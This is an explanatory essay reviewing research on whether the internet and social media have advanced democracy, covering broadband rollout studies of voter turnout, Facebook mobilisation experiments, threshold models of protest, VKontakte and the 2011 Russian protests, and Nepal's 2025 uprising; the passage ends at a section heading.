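# Have the internet and social media advanced democracy? The evidence on polarisation, social ties and civic participation, and what it implies for conversational AI

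## The hopes for the internet and how its effects are measured

The internet grew out of a computer network that the US military funded in the late 1960s, and it reached the general public in the 1990s. Social media such as Facebook and Twitter (now X), where users publish to one another, followed in the 2000s. Both let ordinary people address a large audience at almost no cost, which had previously required a printing press or a broadcasting licence. Many politicians, activists and scholars expected this to strengthen democracy. They thought dictators would lose control of the news and citizens of free countries would take a larger part in public life. Sceptics argued early on that secret police could use the same networks, or that the networks could split the public into groups that no longer heard one another.

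### What the optimists expected

*A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) is the most defiant statement of this hope. John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online. He was angry about a telecommunications act that President Bill Clinton had just signed, which by Barlow's account set a $250,000 penalty for swearing on the internet. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments. He wrote that anyone would be able to enter the new space, whatever their race, wealth or birth, and speak there without fear. He thought censorship might work "for a small time" but would fail once digital media were everywhere. He mentioned elected government only to say that the online world had none and was unlikely to get one. He expected order online to grow out of ethics and enlightened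 self-interest, without the state, so he would have had little interest in whether the internet raised or lowered voter turnout.

American politicians predicted that information technology would bring down dictatorships. *Texting Toward Utopia* (Morozov, 2009) collects some of their remarks. Ronald Reagan compared the microchip to David and totalitarianism to Goliath, Bill Clinton compared censoring the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall, and George W. Bush asked people to imagine how freedom would spread if the internet took hold in China.

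Scholars later expressed these hopes more carefully. *Liberation Technology* (Diamond, 2010) uses its title as a term for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, thought the internet had two advantages over radio and television because it has no single centre for a government to seize, and its users can reply and organise as well as listen. One of his cases is Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old whom police in Guangzhou detained in March 2003 because he could not produce his temporary living permit. Sun died in custody three days later. A local newspaper established that he had been beaten, Chinese websites and chat rooms spread the story, and by June the government had announced the closure of more than 800 detention centres for migrants. But officials also jailed the newspaper's editor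 for a time, and the authorities shut down the website of the lawyer who defended him. Diamond reminded enthusiasts that the Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace, and concluded that the outcome would depend on people, organisations and governments.

The hope that the internet would advance democracy became American foreign policy in January 2010, when Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, proposed a "freedom to connect" in her speech *Internet Freedom* (Clinton, 2010). She likened it to freedom of assembly. The State Department was already working in more than 40 countries to help people whom governments had silenced, and was paying for software to get round censorship. It aimed to equip people who would use such tools "to advance democracy and human rights". Yet Clinton also said that new technologies "do not take sides", just as steel can be used in hospitals or machine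 guns. Few serious optimists thought that technology would advance democracy on its own. They claimed that more communication would, on the whole, help supporters of democracy more than their opponents.

### What the sceptics feared

Evgeny Morozov (2011) attacked that claim about the balance in *The Net Delusion*, which describes governments that censor the internet, fill it with propaganda, watch their opponents through it and keep everyone else content with entertainment. He argued that computers reduce the labour of surveillance. A KGB officer recalled that bugging a single flat took three teams, two to watch the occupants at work and one to break in, drill the wall and repaint it. Because this took so much work, the police had to choose their targets. Once dissidents write to each other on computers, a hidden program can record every keystroke without anyone having to listen in.

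The New Atlantis' *The New Net Delusion* presents Morozov's book as an attack on "cyber-utopianism", the naïve belief that online communication sets people free. Slee (2011), in *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)*, argued that Morozov was criticising something broader, the habit of answering every question about democratic change by starting from the internet instead of from the country concerned. Clinton's speech was Morozov's main example. In *Texting Like It's 1989*, a chapter of the same book, he objected to her comparison of firewalls with the Berlin Wall and of blogs with samizdat, the pamphlets that dissidents passed around in the Soviet bloc. Taken literally, the comparison implies that a dictatorship falls when its firewall does. Morozov did not want to give up on the internet as a force for democracy. Like Diamond, he reasoned from well-chosen cases, and a reader can find cases for either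 side.

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, worried about countries that were already free. *Whose Republic?* (Chander) sums up the thesis of Sunstein's *Republic.com* (2001) as a paradox: the internet might undermine the republic by making it easier to form communities. The risk comes from people choosing what news they see. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) borrowed the phrase "the Daily Me" for a news service that each reader designs alone. A city newspaper or the evening news shows people stories they would never have asked for, and gives millions of people the same topic on the same day. Sunstein thought a diverse democracy needs both the unrequested stories and the shared topics, which a perfect filter would remove.

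Sunstein also drew on social psychology to predict that when like-minded people discuss an issue, the group tends to end up with a more extreme version of the view it started with. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. He argued that it happens because members hear mostly arguments for their own side and because they shift their stated views towards what the group approves of. He did not think this was always bad, since the antislavery and civil rights movements also drew strength from such discussion. Schudson replied in *Shaking Hands* that people share experience through daily life as well as through the media, and that Sunstein's concern was "not misplaced but it is exaggerated".

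By the end of the 2010s, optimism about technology's effect on democracy had faded. Hendrix (2021), in *"Cause for Concern" on Role of Digital Media in Decline of Democracy*, cites a 2019 survey of about 1,000 technologists, officials, researchers and activists, in which 49% expected technology mostly to weaken democracy over the next decade and 33% expected it mostly to strengthen it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, still sees promise in social media as a public sphere open to nearly everyone, though he thinks political owners and the growing power of a few companies now threaten it. Measuring what the networks did, rather than what experts expected, requires other methods and, first, some agreement on what to count.

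### What "advancing democracy" could mean

Barlow and Sunstein could judge the same fact in opposite ways. Software that lets readers pick their own news frees them from editors and ministries, as Barlow wished, but it also removes the unplanned encounters that Sunstein wished to keep. Researchers therefore study narrower outcomes. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) gathered 496 articles and sorted the most common outcomes into ten groups, from trust and turnout to misinformation and online hate. The review leaves out institutions and the conduct of political leaders, which were Morozov's main subject. Six outcomes cover most of what the optimists and sceptics disagreed about.

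*Civic participation* means voting, protesting, volunteering, joining associations, contacting officials and similar acts in public life. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues count both clicking "like" on a political post and marching against a dictatorship as participation, so a rise in participation may be a rise in acts that take very little effort. More participation is also not always better, since a simple count would include the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

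*Political knowledge* is what people can correctly report about candidates, policies and events. Its value is the least disputed of the six. Time spent on political news is a poor measure of it, because people can read a lot and learn things that are false.

*Polarisation* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Issue polarisation* is the distance between the policy positions of opposing political groups. *Affective polarisation* is dislike of people who support the other party, whatever their views on policy. Researchers usually measure this dislike with a *feeling thermometer*, a survey question asking how warmly someone feels towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. The gap can widen because people dislike their opponents more or because they like their own side more. Sunstein's group polarisation is a process that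 concerns opinions and may or may not produce dislike. Some issue polarisation is useful, because voters need parties that differ.

*Trust* usually means the answer to a survey question about confidence in the government, parliament, courts or press. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues count falling trust as harmful in established democracies, but leave the judgement to the reader for authoritarian states, where it may be a step towards freedom. A Chinese reader who trusted the police less after learning how Sun Zhigang died had drawn a sensible conclusion. Arguably, the value of trust in a democracy also depends on whether the institution deserves it.

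*Social ties* are people's contacts with friends, neighbours and fellow members of associations. *Social capital* means the networks, habits of cooperation and trust that let people act together. *Bowling Alone* (2000), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, made its decline in the United States famous. *Atomisation* is the claimed result of that decline, in which people face public life alone. Strong ties do not always serve democracy, since members of a militia can have them too.

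*Freedom from state control* is how far people can speak, read and meet without the government blocking, watching or punishing them. Unlike the other five, it describes a country more than a person, so surveys of individual users cannot determine it.

These outcomes may not improve or worsen together. A woman who starts following politics on her phone might become more likely to vote and better informed about the budget, but also more hostile to the other party and less trusting of parliament. Judging the overall effect on democracy requires deciding how much each change matters, which can't be determined from data alone.

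### Separating cause from coincidence

Malaysia shows why success stories are not enough to measure the internet's effect on democracy. Internet access rose from 15% of the population in 2000 to 66% in 2009. Malaysiakini, an online newspaper outside government control, became the country's most visited news site, and in March 2008 the ruling coalition had its worst election result in half a century. Diamond gives online journalism some of the credit, but admits that its effect is hard to separate from other changes, including a better-educated population and a newly organised opposition.

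The most common kind of study asks people how much they use the internet and how they behave politically, then looks for a *correlation*, a tendency of the two to rise or fall together. Suppose people who read political news online vote more often. The reading may have led them to vote, but people who care about politics both vote and look for news, and education may encourage both habits. Researchers can compare people of the same age, schooling and income, but this accounts only for the differences they measured. Following the same people for several years helps more, because researchers can compare each person with their earlier self. This still fails if someone becomes more interested in politics during a campaign and changes both their reading and their voting as a result. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues included only 24 of the articles they reviewed in their summary of causal evidence.

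A *rollout study* compares similar places or people that got a network at different times or speeds for reasons unrelated to politics. Early broadband often ran over copper telephone wire, where the signal weakens with distance from the local telephone exchange. Two similar streets could therefore have very different connections depending on how far they were from an exchange built decades earlier. This distance serves as an *instrument*, meaning that it changes people's internet access and can affect their political behaviour only through that access. To measure the effect on turnout, for example, the researcher estimates how much access falls with distance and how much turnout changes with distance, then divides the second number by the first.

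This method works only if distance from the exchange affects political outcomes through broadband alone. Exchanges tend to be in town centres, where people vote differently from people in villages, so a careful study compares households within the same area or checks that near and far places followed the same political trend before broadband arrived. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate reflects every use of the connection, including films and shopping, and applies only to people whose access depended on distance. The design also captures *spillovers*, the effects of one person's use on people who do not use the technology or whose own use is unchanged. For example, if broadband puts a local newspaper out of business, neighbours without broadband lose it too, and a comparison of whole towns will include that effect.

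In a *randomised experiment*, the researcher randomly assigns people to two groups and treats the groups differently. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Some experiments change what users see in their feeds. In a *deactivation experiment*, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for some weeks. Such experiments provide the clearest evidence about cause, but also the narrowest. The volunteers may be unusual, the experiment lasts only a few weeks, and those who leave still live among friends who stayed, all of which limits what we can learn about a whole society.

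### Reading the size of an effect

People in experiments don't always do as they are asked, so published results come in two versions. In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 users of a social network, researchers offer 5,000 of them money to leave for a month, and 4,000 do. The other 5,000 get no offer and all stay. At the end, the average thermometer gap is 48 points among those offered money and 50 among those who were not.

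The difference of 2 points is the *intention-to-treat effect*: the average difference between people assigned to a treatment and those not assigned, whether or not they complied. It would be wrong to compare the 4,000 who left with everybody else, because people willing to leave probably differed from the start. But the 2 points understate what leaving does, since a fifth of the group never left. Across 5,000 people the total fall is 10,000 points, and if the offer did nothing to those who stayed, the 4,000 leavers account for all of it:

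effect on those who complied = 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 points

If a tenth of the comparison group had also quit without the offer, the offer would have changed the behaviour of only 70% of people, and the estimated effect of quitting would be 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9 points. Rollout studies do the same division, using distance instead of a lottery. The 2-point figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to pay people to log off, while the larger figure estimates the effect of logging off itself.

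Whether 2.5 points is a lot depends on how much people vary. The *standard deviation* (s.d.) measures the typical spread of an outcome across people, and researchers use it as a common unit to compare effects on different scales. If the thermometer gap has a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is 0.1 s.d. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so 0.1 s.d. of height is 7 millimetres, too little to notice across a room. If 100 people stood in order of how much they dislike the other party, a shift of 0.1 s.d. would move the person in the middle past about four others.

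Small trials cannot detect changes of that size. With 1,000 participants instead of 10,000, chance alone would often produce a difference of up to 3 points in either direction, and the researchers would have to report that they had found no clear effect, which does not mean there was none.

An effect that looks small in standard deviations can also be large in practice. Each person either votes or doesn't, so when 60% vote, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 s.d. therefore means about five more voters in every hundred adults, enough to decide a close election.

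## Voting and attention to political news

Turnout is the best-measured form of civic participation because officials count every ballot. Hopes and fears about the internet lead to opposite predictions about turnout. People who know little about the candidates are less likely to vote, so turnout should rise if the internet makes political information easier to find and lets friends and parties remind people about an election at almost no cost. But broadband also gives people films, games and gossip at home, and those who spend the evening on them may miss the news, which could lower turnout.

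The political scientist Markus Prior made this second argument in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007). When households had only a few television channels, all showing the news at about the same time, people who would have preferred a comedy often watched the news anyway and learned some politics from it. Prior called this *by-product learning*. Cable television and then the internet let them watch comedies at any hour. Prior expected people who like news to follow more of it and everyone else to follow less, so that the two groups would differ more in what they know about politics and how often they vote. He thought many people would choose no news at all, rather than choosing only news they agreed with, as Sunstein feared.

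Earlier media affected political participation in different ways, so they are not a clear guide to the internet's effect. In the United States, radio raised participation and television lowered it, according to research that Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019) cite in *Internet and Politics* as the model for their own work on broadband.

### Germany's telephone wires

*E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) found that broadband lowered turnout in West Germany. The state telephone monopoly had sited its exchanges there in the 1960s, and outside the towns it built wherever it could get land and buildings. The length of the copper wire made no difference to a phone call, but DSL, which later carried broadband over the same wires, stopped working beyond about 4,200 metres. To reach a village farther from its exchange, the company had to lay fibre at €80,000 a kilometre.

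Falck and colleagues studied 3,333 small municipalities that had no exchange of their own, and compared each one only with neighbours on the same exchange. They measured how turnout changed between the elections of 1995–99, before broadband, and those of 2004–08. Municipalities beyond the threshold had broadband coverage about 14 percentage points lower than their neighbours, and their turnout fell by about half a point less. The effect of going from no coverage to full coverage is therefore:

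0.5 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 3.6 points lower turnout

Broadband coverage in these places rose from zero to 77%, which implies that it lowered turnout by about 2.8 percentage points. Turnout fell by 7.5 points over the same period, so broadband would explain more than a third of the decline.

Two checks support this result. In the early 1990s, when nobody had broadband, turnout followed the same trend on both sides of the threshold. Falck and colleagues also compared 1,800 municipalities that were all too far from their own exchange, though some happened to be near another one that could serve them more cheaply. In this comparison, broadband lowered turnout by 3.4 points, though the estimate is less precise.

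Falck and colleagues also studied East Germany, where after reunification engineers installed an advanced type of fibre in some areas that later proved incompatible with DSL. They found no effect on turnout there, but their margin of error was about eight points in either direction, too wide to detect an effect as large as the one in the West.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the choice of instrument. Nina Czernich (2012) used the distance to the exchange itself, without the threshold, and found that broadband raised turnout in Germany's 2005 federal election, the opposite of what Falck and colleagues found. Falck and colleagues object that distance may be correlated with other differences between places, especially in the East, where planners chose the exchange sites in the 1990s. Their objection is reasonable, since only the threshold decided whether a village could get DSL at all.

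The reason turnout fell is less clear. The 2012 version of *E-Lections* linked the fall to national newspapers losing readers. The 2014 article found no clear loss of newspaper circulation and considered television as an explanation instead. Survey data suggested that people with broadband watched about a third of a standard deviation less television, but spent about 80 minutes more on entertainment on Sundays, when Germans vote. Both estimates are only weakly significant.

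The television explanation fits where turnout fell. Turnout fell in federal and state elections, which Germans follow mainly on television, while the drop in local elections was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. West Germans also watched more television news than East Germans and preferred the public channels, which carried most of the political coverage. But Falck and colleagues had no data on what voters knew before and after they got broadband, so the claim that people voted less because they knew less is an inference.

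### Rain and local elections in England

The share of British households with broadband rose from 6% in 2003 to 74% in 2011. Gavazza and colleagues compared broadband subscriptions with turnout in local elections across 7,707 English wards between 2006 and 2010, using the previous year's rainfall as an instrument for subscriptions. Rain damages telephone lines, and a very wet month brings about 15% more reported faults than a dry one, so fewer households subscribe in wetter places. Comparing wards within the same local authority, they estimated that each additional percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout by 0.21 percentage points, from an average of 43%.

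Rain might also affect turnout directly, so Gavazza and colleagues controlled for rain during the campaign and on election day. Oddly, more rain on election day was associated with higher turnout. They also checked whether rainfall predicted turnout in 1996–2000, before broadband spread. One of their two rainfall measures was associated with higher turnout even then, a pattern that would produce a false effect of broadband. The two measures together were not statistically significant, so the check is reassuring but not perfect.

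The English effect is about six times as large as the German one for each point of broadband. Gavazza and colleagues suggest this is partly because they measured subscriptions, while the German study measured access and so estimated an intention-to-treat effect. That difference probably explains little of the gap, because in Germany the 4,200-metre threshold reduced subscriptions by about as much as it reduced access. Gavazza and colleagues also found that local newspapers lost readers in England, which may explain more of the gap.

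The English estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error running from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly twice its size. Differences in rain within a local authority typically changed broadband subscriptions by only a couple of percentage points. If the estimate held for the whole rise in broadband between 2003 and 2011, broadband would have reduced turnout by 14 points, about a third of the average, which is hard to believe.

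Prior's argument predicts that turnout should fall most among people with the least interest in news, and the English results give this some support. Younger and less-educated people were less likely to use the internet for news. In wards with fewer graduates, a one-point increase in broadband lowered turnout by about 0.31 points, while the effect in wards with more graduates was smaller and not clearly different from zero. Turnout also fell more in wards with younger residents. However, the differences between the groups of wards are just short of statistical significance at the usual level, and ward averages cannot show which residents did not vote.

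If poorer and less-educated people stop voting, politicians have less reason to spend money on them. Gavazza and colleagues tested this using the budgets of 113 English local authorities. Each extra point of broadband went with at least 0.26% less spending and 0.29% less local tax. Spending on social housing and social services seemed to fall most, and spending on education least. Broadband also widened the winner's lead over the runner-up, perhaps because voters who get little local news know especially little about challengers. The researchers consider the budget results less conclusive than those on turnout. If the budget results are right, broadband had large effects even on people who didn't use it. A council tenant who never went online could lose services because the neighbours had stopped voting.

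### Italy's reversal

In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) followed Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013. They also used the old telephone network to estimate broadband's effect, since it cost more to bring broadband to exchanges far from the main lines. Broadband substantially lowered turnout in parliamentary elections up to 2008, but the effect then reversed.

They argue that many Italians who stopped voting were tired of the existing parties but still interested in politics. In places with better broadband, more people joined local protest groups that organised online. In 2009 many of these groups came together in the Five-Star Movement, a new party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, which gave disillusioned voters someone to vote for. On this account, broadband did not necessarily make people less political, and some who had stopped voting returned when a party used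 the internet to reach them.

The evidence for the reversal comes from a single parliamentary election, in 2013, when an unusual new populist party did very well. Turnout might not recover in a country without such a party.

A smaller Italian study, *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era* (Poy and Schüller, 2016), also found that turnout in national elections rose where faster broadband had arrived. It used a public programme that extended the faster lines in stages to rural municipalities in the province of Trento. The programme led more households to take up broadband. Votes also shifted between parties, though probably only temporarily.

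### Why the effect differs between countries

The Italian results suggest that broadband lowers turnout at first and raises it once parties and voters have adapted. Norway does not fit this account. Its parliament decided in 1998 to replace dial-up connections throughout the country, and broadband reached about 430 municipalities at different times between 2000 and 2008. *Does High-speed Internet Erode Voter Turnout?* (Ellingsen, Hærnes and Skorge, 2024) compared the growth of coverage between municipal elections with the change in turnout. It found that a rise of 72 percentage points in coverage raised turnout by about one point, and a rise of 41 points in actual subscriptions raised it by 3.8 points. In the same years, broadband was lowering turnout in West Germany and Italy.

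The timing of the rollout did not follow local trends in education or population growth, which supports the method. But municipalities could apply for state money to build the network, and an energetic council might both apply early and be good at getting residents to vote.

Ellingsen and colleagues think Norwegians, especially young ones, added online news to what they already read and watched. Other research on Norway found that national newspapers lost circulation but local ones did not, and that the local papers carried more serious news once they moved online. Broadband also raised the pay of skilled workers relative to others. This inequality may discourage the low-paid from voting, but Ellingsen and colleagues found no evidence that it affected turnout.

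Turnout may therefore depend on what people give up when they go online. West Germans gave up some public television, with its regular news, and the English gave up local newspapers, but Norwegians could still read their local paper on a screen. Malaysians even more clearly gained more political news than they lost, because Malaysiakini offered news outside government control. In Malaysia, which Campante and colleagues describe as a "weakly-democratic context", Luke Miner found higher turnout in areas with more internet use. This explanation fits all five countries better than the date does, but it is still a guess because the countries differ in many other ways.

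There are good reasons to doubt that the early losses would last. The German data come from a time when websites were mostly pages to read and social media played little part in campaigns, and Falck and colleagues caution that they studied only the introduction of the internet. Parties have since moved much of their campaigning online. Broadband also can't draw young people away from the evening news if they never watched it regularly. But entertainment has moved online too, and there is far more of it, so Prior's mechanism could still be at work even if its effect on turnout is now harder to see.

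### A reminder from friends

Unlike the rollout studies, Facebook's voting experiments tested a single message on election day. Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, ran one with the company during the 2010 US congressional elections. Most adult American users who logged in that day saw a notice encouraging them to vote, with a button to say they had voted and photographs of friends who had already pressed it. A small random group saw the notice without the photographs, and another saw no notice. The researchers then checked public records to see who had actually voted.

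The notice with photographs raised turnout slightly, while the plain notice had no measurable effect. Close friends of people who saw the photographs also became more likely to vote, even though the researchers had not changed what those friends saw. This effect through friends added more votes in total than the direct effect.

With an audience of 61 million, a change too small to notice in any one person can produce a great many votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the notice raises a recipient's chance of voting by a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose also that each recipient has ten close friends on the site, and that the message raises each friend's chance by 0.03 points. If the effects simply add up:

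direct effect: 61 million × 0.001 = 61,000 votes

effect through friends: 61 million × 10 × 0.0003 = 183,000 votes

The influence on any one friend is less than a third of the influence on the recipient, yet friends account for three quarters of the extra votes. The total through friends is also more sensitive to small errors. If the true influence on each friend were 0.01 points, a difference that only an enormous experiment could detect, that total would fall to 61,000 votes.

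*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. This was a harder test, because campaigns, newspapers and relatives already urge Americans to vote in presidential elections, and one more reminder usually adds less. Turnout rose again among people who saw the message, and also among their close friends. Facebook employed two of the five researchers and controlled the feed, so outsiders could not easily have run such a trial.

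Reminders may work partly by telling people that an election is happening. In 2026, *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* reported an experiment in which Americans used a simulated Facebook feed. Among 267 people whose feed contained reminders, the number who had heard of an upcoming special election in their state rose from 55 to 131. In a comparison group of the same size, it rose from 44 to 50. People who hear of an election may still not vote, and people in a simulation may pay unusual attention to what they see. But many Americans know little about special elections, so a platform that reminded only one party's supporters could plausibly affect the result of a close one.

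These experiments do not contradict the German and English findings, because they tested a notice on election day rather than years of changed media habits. They also do not imply that using Facebook makes people vote more, and trials that paid users to leave the platform found no clear effect on turnout.

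## Organising protest, and how governments respond

A demonstration depends on numbers, because the police can easily arrest one protester but not a hundred thousand. Someone who wants the government to fall may therefore sensibly wait until enough others are willing to march, and if everyone waits, nobody marches. Social scientists call this a *coordination problem*. Much of the hope that the internet would weaken dictators rested on the idea that it could solve this problem by letting people find out in advance who else was coming.

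### A protest of ten people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before that person will. For example, ten people may all dislike their government but have different thresholds. Ana will march alone, so her threshold is 0. Ben needs one other person to march first, the third person needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine others.

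If none of the ten can see what the others intend, and each assumes the rest will stay at home, only Ana goes to the square, and the police take her away. Suppose instead that the ten can announce their plans on a web page. Ana signs up, Ben sees her name and adds his, a third person sees two names and adds another, and so on until all ten are on the list. The list grows because they learn about one another's plans, not because anyone has become angrier or learned anything new about the government.

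Suppose instead that Ben has moved abroad. Ana signs up, but the next person needs two names and sees one, so the list stops. Nine of the original ten still hold the same opinions, yet the protest has shrunk from ten people to one. The police could get the same result by arresting Ben. They could also frighten Ana into waiting for someone else to go first, and then nobody would sign.

Protests are therefore hard to predict, even for someone who knows how many people are unhappy. The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. The model assumes that people who sign up will come and that a bigger crowd always attracts more people, but an experiment in Hong Kong contradicted the second assumption.

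### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

Democrats in Hong Kong used to march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of 1,234 students the true figure, which was 17%. Those who had guessed too low now expected a larger turnout, and those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one.

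The students did the opposite of what the threshold model predicts. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who received the true figure marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not receive it. That is a drop of 2.1 percentage points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not, a rise of 6.4 points. Both results rest on few people, since only 37 of the 1,234 students marched.

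A student who thinks the march will be large enough without them can stay at home and still benefit from whatever it achieves. Cantoni and colleagues also found that students thought a large march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Some may have wanted to show their friends how committed they were, which is easier in a small crowd.

The researchers do not expect this pattern everywhere. Hong Kong still protected freedom of assembly in 2016, and anyone who missed one march could join the next. In a single uprising that either the dictator or the protesters must lose, large numbers may well encourage people to join. Showing people how many others plan to come could therefore reduce turnout at a routine march in one country and help start a revolution in another.

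### VKontakte and the Russian protests of 2011

It is hard to tell from the famous uprisings whether social networks cause protests. Anger can lead people both to use social networks and to protest, and when most of a country's protest happens in one place, such as Tahrir Square in Cairo, researchers have no other places to compare it with. Russia offered a better test in December 2011, when fraud in the parliamentary elections set off unexpected demonstrations in many cities. These cities differed in how many of their residents used VKontakte (VK), the country's dominant social network.

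Some of these differences were accidental. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and offered membership to students through a university forum. These students drew in friends and relatives at home, so cities that happened to send many students to the university in Durov's years gained an early and lasting lead in VK use. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) used the number of students from each of 625 cities in Durov's five-year cohort as an instrument for VK use. They controlled for the number from each city who had studied at the university slightly earlier or later, so that a city's general links with the university would not distort the result.

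They estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points, and the number of protesters by 19%. This is a large effect because only about 13% of the cities in their tables had a protest that weekend (their introduction gives a higher figure, 133 of the 625, or about 21%). VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested in the last years of the Soviet Union, in 1997–2002 or in 2005, which makes it less likely that VK had simply spread fastest in cities already prone to protest.

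The study's *Online Corrigendum* (2023) reports that the original analysis used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, and therefore wrong distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which served as control variables. Once the distances were corrected, the number of students in Durov's cohort barely predicted VK use. A standard measure of an instrument's strength, which should be above about 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. The corrigendum attributes this to the two distances being so closely correlated that the calculation cannot separate them. Using driving distances instead of straight-line distances raised the measure to 14, and the estimated effect on the probability of a protest became 4.3 percentage points instead of 4.6.

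The technical explanation is not entirely convincing, because when two measures overlap too much, the estimate for each usually becomes imprecise, and here both were precise. Cities that were close to Saint Petersburg given their distance from Moscow also had more VK users, so geography may explain part of what the study attributes to Durov's fellow students. But the instrument works with driving distances, which are also closely correlated, and cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests even with the corrected straight-line distances. The finding probably holds, but its size is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 11.6 points in the preferred correction.

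VK apparently increased protest by helping people organise, rather than by turning them against the government. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in a book chapter also called *Social media and protest participation*, report that cities with more VK users gave the government, if anything, more votes, and that political posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to it. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, and people used these groups to exchange practical details.

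The most telling evidence comes from cities where users were split between VK and Facebook. For the same total number of users, protests were smaller where the split was more even, although Enikolopov and colleagues could detect this clearly only in larger cities. A likely reason is that someone on VK could not see that a friend had joined a protest group on Facebook. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, so the split should not have mattered if news was what brought people out. Below a certain level, VK use made no difference to protests, as one would expect if a protest needs enough connected people to start.

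### Phones in Africa and Facebook's new languages

Mobile phones seem to have had a similar effect in Africa, increasing protest during economic downturns but not at other times. Manacorda and Tesei (2020) combined maps of phone coverage across the continent from 1998 to 2012 with records of protests and surveys asking people whether they had taken part. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in places with frequent storms, and they used storm frequency as an instrument to estimate the effect of coverage. In a downturn people have more to complain about, and those without work lose less by spending a day protesting. Phones also made people respond more to whether their neighbours were protesting, which fits the threshold model.

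Facebook began in English and added other languages over several years from 2008, so people could use it in their own language earlier in some places than in others. Fergusson and Molina (2019), in *Facebook Causes Protests*, compared protests across many countries before and after Facebook added a language spoken there, and found that Facebook increased them. This design is less reliable than the Russian one because Facebook had reason to translate first for languages with many keen internet users. Records of protests also usually come from news reports, which may have become more complete once journalists could find protests on Facebook.

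Each of these studies has weaknesses, but they use different methods in different settings, and all find that easier communication makes protest more likely when people already have a grievance. More protest does not necessarily advance democracy. Enikolopov and colleagues note that easier organising may also help extremists and people who commit hate crimes.

### How Nepal's government fell

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Discord, because they had not registered with the authorities as a Supreme Court order required. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was nearly 23%, and for weeks young Nepalis had been sharing videos under the hashtag #NepoBaby that contrasted ordinary life with the luxuries of politicians' children, one of whom had built a Christmas tree out of Louis Vuitton boxes. Because of the timing,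 many saw the ban as an attempt to silence them.

*From Streets to Discord* (Mulmi, 2025) describes how quickly the protest then grew. An informal conversation on the messaging app Viber turned into public calls on Instagram, and the organisers used a server on Discord, a chat service designed for gamers, as their communication centre. On 8 September, thousands of people, many in school uniform, marched on parliament in Kathmandu. When a few stormed the building, the security forces fired live ammunition, and by nightfall 19 protesters had died across the country. Videos of the shooting spread widely. The next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court, party offices and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. By 24 September the death toll had reached 74.

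In terms of the threshold model, the ban gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day, and everyone knew that everyone else had it. People could still see who planned to come, because Discord and Instagram remained in use. The crowds grew after the killings because so many people were furious, even though the greater danger should have raised their thresholds for joining.

With the government gone, members of the Discord server debated who should lead the country and held a poll on 10 September. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won with half the votes, and two days later she became Nepal's first female prime minister. *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026) reports that 7,586 of the server's 154,300 members voted, or about 5%. Karki therefore won with fewer than 4,000 votes in a country of some 30 million people. Members came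 from many countries, and because the forum was anonymous, nobody could be sure who was voting.

The poll gave the protesters a candidate, but it had no legal force. The constitution did not allow a former chief justice who was not in parliament to become prime minister, so the president invoked a "doctrine of necessity" to appoint Karki as head of an interim government until elections. Balendra Shah, a rapper turned mayor of Kathmandu, had also backed her, and his support probably mattered at least as much as the poll.

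In the election on 5 March 2026, Shah, now standing for the Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), beat Oli by almost 50,000 votes in a constituency that Oli had won six times. Four days later, Gyawali reported that the RSP was on course for a two-thirds majority in parliament. During the campaign, a teenager too young to vote asked on Reddit how to win over their parents. Someone advised opening the parents' Facebook account, blocking the leaders they liked and following Shah instead.

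### Do quick protests leave weak organisations?

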